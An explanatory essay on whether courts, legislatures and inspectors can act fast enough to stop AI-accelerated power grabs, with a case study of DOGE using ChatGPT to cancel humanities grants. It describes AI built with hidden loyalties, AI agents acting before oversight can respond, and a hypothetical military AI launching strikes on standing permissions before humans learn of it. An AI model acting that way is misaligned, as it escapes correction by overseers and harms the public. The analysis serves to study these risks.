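# Whether courts, legislatures and inspectors can stop an AI-accelerated power grab in time, and make their rulings stick

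## What courts, legislatures and inspectors do when someone seizes power unlawfully

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take or keep power that the law does not give them. The person may be a general, a president, a senior official or the head of a company. Stopping one is largely the job of public bodies. Courts can declare an act unlawful and order it to end. Legislatures control public money and can remove leaders. Inspectors and auditors find out what officials are doing and report it. All of these bodies take time to act and rely on other people to carry out their decisions. Artificial intelligence could make both limits matter more, because it could let a leader act faster and with fewer human helpers.

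### Sudden and gradual power grabs

The most familiar power grab is the military coup. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a worldwide list of coups, define a coup attempt as an open, illegal move by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat whoever heads the government. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, described how such coups work in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (Filan 2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their compatriots, and most want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince everyone in uniform that the coup has already succeeded. They take the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects aloud, others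 go along and the announcement becomes true. Sometimes the plotters call the top officers to a meeting and tell them that everyone has agreed, and nobody speaks up. A small part of the army can win this way even when most soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers do not know they are the majority. This account suggests that the first hours matter a great deal, and that a court or parliament can influence the outcome without troops. An early public ruling or vote against the plotters shows hesitant soldiers that the coup could still fail.

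Unlike Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, the term "power grab" includes a sitting president who takes more power than the office carries and a company leader who seizes power from outside the state.

Scholars have several names for overreach by a sitting leader and use them differently. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* separates executive coups from "executive aggrandizement". *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* (Cleary and Öztürk, 2022) explains that an executive coup is a sudden break, such as the 1992 "autogolpe", or self-coup, in which President Alberto Fujimori shut down Peru's congress, while aggrandizement is gradual. Davidson uses "executive coup" for the gradual process as well, and gives Venezuela as the clearest complete case. It was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. In the gradual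 process, the leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to move power into the executive, and there may be no single day on which the old order ends.

Bermeo finds that open coups have declined since the Cold War while aggrandizement, in which a leader gradually gains power through elections and legislatures, has increased. Aggrandizement is awkward to oppose because defenders of democracy want to protect those same institutions, though Bermeo also judges the current mix of backsliding easier to reverse than the older one. The difference for judges and legislators is largely how long they have to respond. They have hours in a sudden coup and years during aggrandizement, but the leader can use those years to replace the judges.

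In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, seizes control of a state by using AI to do work that would otherwise need many human supporters. The term comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt one, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

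Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this protection in several ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person, which they call singular loyalty. A developer could build in a hidden loyalty that takes effect later. A handful of executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. They apply this argument to gradual overreach as well as sudden coups, and to company heads as well as heads of state. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a chief executive's robot factories switch to making drones when the government tries to break up the company.

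### What each body can do

Courts can respond to an unlawful government act in two ways. They can rule on the act itself, either by formally stating that a policy is unlawful (a declaratory judgment) or by cancelling it (a vacatur). They can also issue an injunction, which orders an agency or an official to do something or to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025), a briefing by the US Congress's research staff, explains that someone who disobeys an injunction risks a penalty, while someone who keeps enforcing a cancelled policy does not until a judge adds an injunction.

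Full cases take months or years, so the orders that matter most in an emergency are provisional. A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are until a hearing, and in US federal courts it normally lasts no more than fourteen days. A judge can grant it on sworn written statements alone, even without telling the other side, which is useful when a warning might prompt the act the applicant fears. A preliminary injunction forbids or requires an action while the court decides the case. It usually takes longer because the other side must first have notice and a hearing. For either order, the applicant must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer harm that nobody could repair later, that the balance of fairness favors them, and that the order would benefit the public.

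A stay suspends another order or ruling, often during an appeal. Stays can help either side, since a court can stay a government policy and a higher court can stay the injunction blocking the policy.

In *When May a Judge Decide a Case Without a Jury?* (2023), published by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, Judge Curtis Collier gives an example of the system working. On March 7, 1965, police in Alabama beat and arrested people marching from Selma to Montgomery for Black voting rights. Martin Luther King asked a federal court to stop the state from interfering with a second march. The court held an emergency hearing, heard King testify, and granted the order ten days after the beatings. The marchers then completed their route. Ten days was quick for a case with live witnesses, but longer than the week after which Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful.

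Courts can enforce these commands by holding anyone who disobeys them in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to make the person comply, for instance through a growing fine or a jail term that ends when they obey. Criminal contempt punishes the person for having disobeyed. A president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt.

An injunction binds more people than the official named in the lawsuit. Under Rule 65(d) of the federal court rules, in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, it binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else who knowingly acts together with them, provided they have actual notice of it. A clerk who processes a forbidden payment after hearing of the order could therefore be punished too. The rule depends on people all along the chain hearing of the order and having something to lose.

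Legislatures have a wider set of tools, but most of them are slower. Committees can hold hearings, question witnesses and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for testimony or documents. A chamber can censure an official, which has no legal effect but may damage the official politically. In the United States, the House of Representatives can impeach a president or other official, and the Senate can then remove that person by a two-thirds vote. Congress can also end a declared national emergency and the special powers that came with it, although the president can veto the attempt. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force.

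Congress can also refuse funds, since no agency may lawfully spend money that Congress has not provided. This may be the strongest tool of all in the long run, but it works only if the officials who make the payments respect the refusal, and they work for the executive. During the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln spent funds that Congress had not authorised, as Rozenshtein notes.

Inspectors and auditors supply the facts that courts and legislatures act on. An inspector general is an official inside a government agency who audits and investigates it with some independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes these officials as nonpartisan by design and responsible for detecting and preventing waste, fraud and abuse. Their modern role dates from the Inspector General Act of 1978. The law requires them to report to both the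 executive and Congress, which Brookings (2019) describes as unusual among federal posts. This makes them useful against a power grab, because the head of an agency cannot lawfully keep their findings within the agency. They can recommend changes but cannot order them, so their findings cannot stop a power grab unless someone with more authority acts on them. The same is largely true of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

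### Two questions: time and obedience

Alexander Hamilton described this weakness in May 1788. In *The Federalist 78*, one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed US constitution, he argued that judges should keep their posts during good behaviour, in practice usually for life, because courts are weak. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". Courts can take no active step of their own and need the executive's help even to give their judgments effect.

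Courts still depend on the executive to enforce their judgments, as Hamilton wrote. When a federal judge orders someone to jail for contempt, the arrest is made by the US Marshals Service, which is part of the Department of Justice and so answers to the president. Congress is not much better placed. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* describes two main options for a chamber whose subpoena goes unanswered. It can ask executive-branch prosecutors to bring a criminal case, or ask a court for a judgment, which again depends on the executive for enforcement.

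Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, argues that courts are less helpless than this suggests, because they can impose penalties other than jail and appoint their own deputies to enforce orders. Enforcement is also hardest when the executive itself is breaking the law. Against a company leader, a court can normally rely on the government's officers to carry out its orders.

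Hamilton observed that courts do not act on their own initiative and that they need others to carry out their judgments. Any attempt to seize power therefore raises two questions: does the court, legislature or inspector act in time, and does anyone carry out the decision?

Oversight fails because of a speed gap when an action is finished, and hard to undo, before any oversight body can stop it. If an official deletes a set of public records overnight and a judge hears of it in the morning, an order to stop the deletion would come too late, even if marshals were ready to enforce it. Compensation is a poor substitute, because plaintiffs who challenge the legality of federal policies generally cannot get money damages.

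A failure of obedience, or enforcement gap, occurs when a ruling comes in time but nobody who could carry it out does so. If a judge orders an agency on Monday to release a grant by Friday and no official releases it, a faster court would have changed nothing. In practice, delay and disobedience can occur together. An agency that appeals, asks for clarification and complies a little at a time may finish what it set out to do without ever openly defying the judge. It still helps to identify which failure occurred in each case, since emergency hearings don't make officials obey, and having loyal marshals doesn't speed up a ruling.

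Both gaps also weaken courts' influence over cases that never reach them. Hamilton thought much of a court's value lay in deterrence, because legislators who expect judges to object will moderate an unjust law before they pass it. The same is presumably true of presidents and their officials. But the expectation deters them only if they believe the objection will come before they finish and somebody will act on it.

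Several legal scholars have now asked these questions about AI. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda first published by Lawfare and now on the Institute for Law and AI's website, asks how injunctions can stay effective when government AI acts at a speed and scale that outpace court procedure. It also asks whether engineers can design government AI to comply with court orders automatically. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued in an October 2025 lecture that presidential action in an AI-driven emergency will be complete before Congress can react. Rozenshtein also described AI as a "cognitive proxy" that could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the government, removing the friction that independent-minded civil servants now create. Forethought focuses on obedience, and in particular on the employees and soldiers who can currently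 refuse orders.

Davidson and colleagues disagree with Rozenshtein about how advanced the AI would have to be. Writing in April 2025, Davidson and colleagues had in mind systems far more capable than any that then existed, able to surpass the best human experts. Rozenshtein argued six months later that existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough. Their claims are partly about different events, since Davidson and colleagues describe an outright seizure of the state and Rozenshtein describes a steady concentration of power that looks lawful. All three works argue from how institutions operate and what AI can do, and none documents a power grab carried out with AI. How seriously to take their warnings depends on how quickly courts, legislatures and inspectors act, and how often governments obey them.

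If a leader can act before courts, legislatures and inspectors can respond, or can ignore them, it matters more whether AI systems refuse unlawful orders. Refusing requires an AI to judge what the law allows, and there is less need to rely on that judgment if these institutions can stop the leader.

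## When review comes too late

### The timing condition

A court or legislature can prevent an unlawful act only if it finishes its work before the act becomes practically irreversible. That work has four steps, which usually follow one another, so their times add up:

detection + filing + ruling + compliance < time until the action is practically irreversible

Both sides of the inequality count from the moment the action starts.

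Detection is the time until somebody who is able and willing to object learns what is happening. It can easily be the longest step, because officials who are breaking the law have good reason to keep quiet. It can also take no time if, for example, a government announces a policy a month ahead, so that opponents can have their court papers ready on the first day. Inspectors contribute mainly to detection.

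Filing is the time it takes to find a lawyer and a plaintiff whom the action harms, collect some evidence and put a request before a judge. In a legislature, the equivalent is getting the matter onto the agenda. Ruling is the time the body then takes to issue a binding order. A temporary restraining order is enough, because the aim is to halt the action, not yet to settle the case. Compliance is the time from the order until the action stops. The order has to reach the people doing the work, and they have to obey it. If nobody obeys, this step never ends, so the enforcement gap also breaks the condition, however quickly the judge ruled.

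An action is "practically irreversible" once undoing it, even if still possible, would cost so much or take so long that the remedy would no longer help the people it was meant for.

Suppose the head of an election agency unlawfully orders staff to remove 300,000 people from the voter roll and destroy every copy of their registrations. Detection takes two days, because the first outsiders to notice are voters who happen to check their status. Filing, ruling and compliance take one day each, so review takes five days in total. Human staff who delete 10,000 registrations a day would need 30 days to finish, so the court's ruling stops them after 50,000 and the other 250,000 survive. AI agents could delete all 300,000 in six hours, before anyone outside the agency knows they have started.

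A faster judge would help very little in this example. Cutting the ruling from a day to an hour still leaves a review of about four days. Even if filing, ruling and compliance were instant, detection would take two days, which is too long. If every step ran ten times faster, the review would take twelve hours, still twice as long as the deletion.

Now suppose a separate institution keeps a copy of the voter roll for 90 days. The agents still finish in six hours, but the registrations can be restored until the copy expires, so a five-day review is comfortably in time even though it is no faster than before. Reversibility therefore matters as much as speed.

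Government actions differ greatly in how far a later ruling can undo them. A government that cancels grants, as the United States did with humanities grants in 2025, can pay the money later, although an organisation that has laid off its staff in the meantime may not recover. A deleted record is gone unless somebody kept a copy. A deported person can return in principle, but the court has no power over the government that now holds them. No ruling can reverse a death. Sometimes a ruling must come before a fixed date to be of use. If a judge restores voters to the roll the day after an election, they have still missed the chance to vote in it.

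When review comes too late, the people harmed have only after-the-fact remedies, which the Lawfare research agenda on government AI describes as possibly useless. The agenda also identifies ways AI could slow review. AI systems will not leak to the press by default, as human officials sometimes do, so detection could take longer. An AI system acting online may not reveal that it works for the government, so the people it harms may not know whom to sue. AI could therefore delay review while also speeding up the power grab.

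### Three kinds of speed

The claim that AI is too fast for oversight can mean that single actions finish in seconds, that thousands of actions happen at once, or that AI improves faster than institutions adapt. A response to one of these problems may not help with the others.

Rozenshtein uses an imagined cyber operation to show how fast a single action can be. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the electrical grid on the US east coast. Thirty milliseconds later an AI system at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare headquarters, detects the intrusion and estimates a 99.7 percent probability that it is preparation for an attack. Within another second, the system rejects monitoring, counter-probing and blocking as inadequate, decides to strike back, and determines that permissions humans gave it in advance authorize the strike. Three minutes after the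 first probe, it has taken the foreign military's air defences offline and disrupted its communications and power grids. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, after it is finished. The president is told at 7:30, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN later that day.

No court or committee could complete four steps in three minutes. But the machine acted on a standing permission that people had written in advance, and a legislature could spend months examining that permission before anyone used it. At that stage, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than speed, because Congress cannot review a delegation of authority it does not know exists. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI that is both hard to understand and part of classified programmes.

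The scenario is not a power grab, either, because the target is foreign and the president has lost control of events along with everyone else. It would be closer to one if somebody used the same tools against domestic opponents. The Lawfare agenda mentions hacking a rival politician. Such an operation could copy years of private messages in a few minutes, and no later order could make the people who read them forget what they learned.

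Rozenshtein also describes an emergency in which speed seems to matter less than the lecture suggests. After an AI-assisted attack on American infrastructure, the president invokes emergency powers within hours, and AI systems begin to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the surveillance continues. Congress could not have reacted within those hours, but if the monitoring is still running a year later, a judge can still order it switched off. If it survives, the likelier reasons are that judges tend to defer to presidents in emergencies, which Rozenshtein also stresses, and that Congress lacks the will to act.

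The agenda's section "Quicker Coordinated Action Evading Review" describes a problem of scale as well as pace. It argues that AI systems can decide and act together at superhuman speed, and that courts may lose the chance to stop unlawful government action while it is still going on. This can happen even if no single action is fast. If an agency sends 50,000 dismissal notices in an hour, each dismissal may take weeks to become final, but courts would have only those weeks to hear an enormous number of cases. A judge can still keep up if one order can halt the whole programme, but if each person has to sue separately, most of the dismissals will become final without review.

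When an agency relies on human staff, outsiders also get some warning. To get thousands of employees to do something on the same morning, the agency has to write instructions, hold meetings and train people, and any of those people may talk. Rozenshtein imagines a single government system that identifies every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action for each one. Officials would still have to make the arrests, which limits the pace. But when the action is a change in a database, such as cancelling a permit or freezing a payment, AI agents need no officials, and there may be very little preparation to notice.

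*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports an official's figures for Maven, a system that helps the US armed forces find targets. Operators once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Software that recognises objects in images raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's AI model, raised it to 5,000. Lawyers and commanders who once reviewed 100 targets a day would now face fifty times as many, and would have to review each one far more quickly or let most through unreviewed.

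The remaining kind of speed is the growth of AI capability itself. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes around 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found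 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up roughly four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps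 ten. Cotra considers this estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. At that pace, the five-day review in the voter roll example would feel like fifty days. The comparison is limited, because the estimate concerns AI research at one company and is weak evidence of how fast an agency could rewrite its records. But it does suggest that an organisation with the best AI might get much more done than a court without it in the same number of days.

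Faster progress makes the assumptions behind oversight go out of date, though it does not shorten any particular action. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's earlier measurements, found that for recent models the length of software task that AI can complete was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that rate held for the two years between congressional elections, the tasks would become about a hundred times longer. The author warns that the measurements cover only coding, on which AI companies concentrate. Still, a legislature that spends two years on a rule about what agents may do unsupervised could easily end up with one written for systems unlike those in use.

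Outside experts also have trouble keeping up. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The finding reached the public sixteen weeks after that date, and METR had far better access than any court or committee normally gets. The delay did no serious harm, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But detection may become harder still. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The newest models are often private, too, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic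 shows up clearly only when its unreleased models are counted.

This matters most for a power grab by a company leader, who would have the strongest systems before anyone outside the company knew what they could do. Rose Hadshar, who worked on Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups, said more generally in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and doubted that they would work at AI speeds without deliberate effort.

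### What software cannot hurry

A good reply to all of this is that seizing a country involves much more than computer operations. Somebody has to occupy buildings, persuade soldiers and officials to accept the new rulers, win recognition from banks and foreign governments, and hold the territory. These steps take days to years whatever the software does. The right side of the timing condition depends on the slowest step the plotters cannot do without, so speeding up the quicker steps doesn't change it. If a group disables a ministry's computers in three minutes but needs a fortnight to win over the army, the courts have a fortnight to act.

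Steckler reports that US forces in the war in Iran struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, while Maven could help process 5,000 a day. The two numbers measure different things and may not come from the same weeks, but they suggest that aircraft, munitions and commanders' choices limited the campaign more than software did. Steckler adds that the faster targeting has not brought strategic success.

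Physical AI is also not yet advanced enough to replace an army's soldiers. According to Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, every unmanned system in the war in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot, and some need a whole crew. Guidance software has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but a person still flies them. An autonomous army would require better sensors and onboard computers, far more manufacturing capacity, and replacements for Chinese components, which have no substitutes yet. A plotter without such an army needs human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

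Governments are slow to adopt technology even when it works. The US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. Steckler asks how an institution that needs twelve years to change a fitness test could quickly change the way it fights. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) notes that long trials and quarrels between the services delayed the wide use of early laser-guided bombs and the US Navy's first networks for managing battles, even though both already worked. It goes on to contrast later technology with these cases. The Lawfare article raises concerns about government AI, yet it calls the government's adoption of software famously slow and expects it to keep lagging behind private companies.

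The reply is convincing for a military coup, an armed takeover by a company and any other attempt by outsiders to displace a government by force. Reviewers then have at least days to act, and often much longer. But plotters could use the quick steps to weaken review during the slow ones. If agents lock judges out of the courts' filing system and cut off legislators' communications on the first morning, the people trying to stop the plotters can do less with the fortnight it takes to win over the army.

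This safeguard is much weaker against a leader who is already in office. A sitting president already has the buildings, recognition and command of the army that a coup plotter would need days or years to acquire. The remaining steps may be largely administrative, such as dismissing officials, redirecting payments, revoking permissions, opening investigations and changing who may vote. The government already does much of this by computer, and software can make it much faster.

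Slow adoption gives less protection here, too. Steckler expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and expand than drones, though they also meet institutional resistance. A power grab also doesn't require the whole government to adopt AI. Rozenshtein recounts that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a small unit close to President Trump, used a freely available model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. The relevant pace is that of the quickest office with access to important systems, which is hard to judge from the average agency's record. Company leaders don't have to wait for government procurement.

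Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers, as political will shortens reviews and wins over reluctant staff, though some technical and industrial problems would remain. In a declared emergency, a leader might claim similar urgency as a respectable reason to remove the tests and approvals that give courts time. Steckler recommends keeping military testing and oversight but modernising them, mainly for soldiers' safety and trust in the systems.

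Review can also come too late to stop a gradual power grab, because one that takes years may also take years to detect. Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue while a small group, using AI that works for it, chooses the candidates and sets foreign policy. Outsiders would know little about the deals and could find it hard to tell ordinary corruption from a lasting transfer of power. By the time a court had a case that clearly showed the difference, the people it needed to restrain might already control appointments to the court.

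## How fast courts can stop a government

On the evening of January 27, 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to pause most grants and loans from five o'clock the next afternoon. Nonprofit groups sued the next day, and a federal judge suspended the pause minutes before it was due to start. Later that year, another judge took almost four months to suspend the cancellation of about 1,400 humanities grants, and thirteen months to rule it unlawful. The same rules applied in both cases, but the first judge could act faster mainly because the government had announced its plan before carrying it out.

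### From the act to the appeal

A lawsuit against a government policy usually passes through the stages below. The times are rough estimates for a US federal court when the applicant asks for urgent treatment.

| Stage | Usual time | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a plaintiff | Hours to weeks, or never | Secrecy, or harm too general to sue over |
| Filing | One day to a few weeks | Collecting sworn evidence |
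| Temporary restraining order | Same day to one week | Doubts about urgency or legal power |
| Preliminary injunction | Three weeks to three months | Written arguments, and evidence the government holds |
| Stay | Hours to a few weeks in each court | Requests to several courts in turn |
| Appeal | Six months to a year and a half | Full argument, and sometimes a rehearing |

Finding a plaintiff can be the slowest step. Federal courts hear only people who have standing, which means that a government action has injured them or soon will, and that a ruling could help. A worker with a dismissal letter can prove this quickly, but people whom the government harms in secret may never manage it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who believed that US intelligence agencies were intercepting their calls abroad, because they could not show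 that it was happening to them. People also usually cannot sue over damage that everyone shares, such as the weakening of a public body.

Once there is a plaintiff, a court can issue a restraining order within hours. That is still too slow for some actions. In March 2025, for example, some deportation flights were already in the air when a judge ordered them back.

A preliminary injunction takes longer, partly because the government holds much of the evidence. Plaintiffs normally cannot demand documents or question officials under oath until later in the case, so they often ask for the injunction knowing little about how officials reached the decision. If the decision concerns national security, the government may refuse to disclose the documents at all.

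The government can then ask for a stay, first from the same judge and then from higher courts. Appeal judges sometimes suspend an order just to give themselves time to read the papers. On June 12, 2025, a judge in San Francisco ordered President Trump to return control of California's National Guard to the state's governor, three days after the state sued. An appeals court suspended the order the same evening. A week later it extended the suspension for the length of the appeal, reasoning that judges owe great deference to a president's decision that unrest calls for troops. Such deference slows courts most in a declared emergency, when a fast order would be most useful.

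Appeals take much longer than stays. In April 2025 a judge barred the Environmental Protection Agency from canceling $20 billion in climate grants. An appeals court upheld the injunction almost sixteen months later, and the government could still go quickly to the Supreme Court (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *Appeals court upholds injunction blocking EPA from axing $20B in climate grants*).

The government can also end a case by withdrawing the policy, because courts decide only live disputes and a case becomes moot once there is no policy left to block. The budget office rescinded its memo on the grant pause within two days. The trial judge blocked the policy anyway, but an appeals court later vacated the block because the withdrawal had made the lawsuit moot, as Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. The nonprofits had stopped the pause, but they lost the order that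 would have made a second attempt riskier. A government that expects to lose can withdraw a policy and try again in another form, and its opponents must then start over from the first stage.

### Trump v. CASA and orders that protect everyone

Until mid-2025, one district judge could forbid the government to apply a policy to anyone, including people who were not part of the lawsuit. Such an order, called a universal injunction, suited emergencies because the first plaintiff to win one could stop the policy for everyone.

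On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* that universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress has given federal courts. Under the ruling, a judge may give the plaintiffs "complete relief" but may not go further merely to protect other people. The case arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, but the justices did not decide whether that order was lawful.

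The main replacement is the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must normally certify the class first, after checking that its members are numerous and that their claims raise common questions, and this can take months. But the Supreme Court held in May 2025, in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, that judges may temporarily protect a proposed class before certifying it. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order again, this time for a provisional class of affected children.

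State governments can also sue and argue that only a broad order would fully protect them. Courts may still be able to cancel an agency's policy altogether under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, because *CASA* left that question open.

So far the change has made emergency cases more complicated but not hopeless. A class action works best when the government treats everyone alike, such as by sending them all the same notice. If an AI system writes a different reason for each person, the government can argue that every case needs its own hearing. The government made a version of this argument in the humanities case.

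### How DOGE ended the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books, archives and public programmes. Its chair decides on each grant proposal after outside experts, staff and a council made up mainly of private citizens have reviewed it. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, in three days. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs how this happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, making the cancellations the best documented case of a government using AI in an unlawful mass decision.

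It began with presidential orders against programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated how closely each grant made under President Biden related to these subjects. On March 12, 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

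Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to the president's orders. He asked whether it related "at all to DEI" and required a yes or no with an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the applications. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for a project on Chinese American veterans, but no for one involving veterans in West Texas. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets used to choose which grants to end.

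The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE wrote the notices and sent them from an outside email account under McDonald's typed name. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived.

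The dates in the table come from McMahon's ruling and, for later events, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online record of the case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

| Date | Event | Days since first notices |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2025 | DOGE begins sending notices | 0 |
| May 1, 2025 | Three scholarly associations sue | 30 |
| May 12, 2025 | The Authors Guild and seven grant recipients sue | 41 |
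| July 25, 2025 | Judge grants a preliminary injunction | 115 |
| December 18, 2025 | Judge orders the government to produce DOGE's records | 261 |
| May 7, 2026 | Judge rules the terminations unconstitutional | 401 |
| July 6, 2026 | Government appeals | 461 |

No one sued for the first month. The judge then moved fairly quickly, combining the two lawsuits within days and refusing the government extra time. Written arguments closed on June 20, but *CASA* came a week later, and the judge reopened them to ask what kind of order was still allowed. The judge settled on a temporary order for a proposed class of about 1,400 recipients, so *CASA* delayed protection by no more than five weeks.

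Most of the later delay came from problems getting evidence. The government first produced 27 documents by McMahon's count, or 23 by the Clearinghouse's, and none revealed the use of ChatGPT. In October 2025 a stay imposed by the court's chief judge also held up the exchange of evidence. After the December order, the government produced about 3,700 more documents but withheld 96 as legally privileged. The judge rejected all of those privilege claims in February 2026.

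The missing documents limited what the plaintiffs could win early on. In July 2025 the judge found that they had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked the authority to end the grants, but granted the injunction on free speech grounds. Ten months later, with the emails and testimony available, the judge ruled for them on DOGE's authority as well. The judge also found that the terminations punished disfavoured viewpoints and discriminated by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. The judge held that the government could not blame ChatGPT, because once officials adopt an AI system's classifications, those classifications are the government's own.

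### What the rulings restored

The July 2025 injunction suspended the terminations for the proposed class and stopped NEH from giving the money to anyone else. It did not order NEH to pay, so the agency could obey it and still withhold the money. The Authors Guild told its members that NEH was refusing to release more funds during the lawsuit. Under the Tucker Act, claims for money owed under a federal contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court cannot hear a claim while a lawsuit over the same facts is pending elsewhere, so plaintiffs who want both a ruling against the policy and their money may have to pursue them one after the other.

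When the judge issued the final ruling in May 2026, the terminations were still in effect in practice. The permanent injunction required the government to withdraw the notices and tell every recipient, and barred it from ending the grants again on the same grounds. It again did not require immediate payment. That August, an appeals court similarly blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay, according to *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026).

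The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) did start restoring grants, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026). Recipients had to submit a form showing that they were still willing and able to finish their projects. The agency warned that processing every request could take several months and that it might refuse some, for example if an organisation no longer had qualified people to do the work. Approved projects would get three months to restart, plus an extension based on the time they had left when DOGE cancelled them. NEH would refund eligible costs from the interruption but add no money to the original grants.

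Some recipients had planned a year around this money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book, alleged that her grant required her to take a year's leave from her university. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship that depended on NEH funding. The state humanities councils won a ruling in August 2025 in a separate Oregon case over their funding. Their federation told NPR (2025) that they were still operating without their federal money and that many had already laid off staff.

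The rulings also did not reopen the NEH offices and programmes that the government had closed. The judge dismissed the claims about those closures in July 2025, partly for lack of standing. The American Historical Association (2025) announced an appeal two weeks later. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) gave the date for oral argument as May 29, 2026, almost fourteen months after the notices went out.

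### How much time AI saved

ChatGPT probably saved DOGE a few days. Its answers fill about 1,160 rows of a spreadsheet. One person spending one or two minutes on each grant description would have needed 19 to 39 hours, at most a working week, and DOGE had two people on the task. NEH's staff had already rated the grants without ChatGPT.

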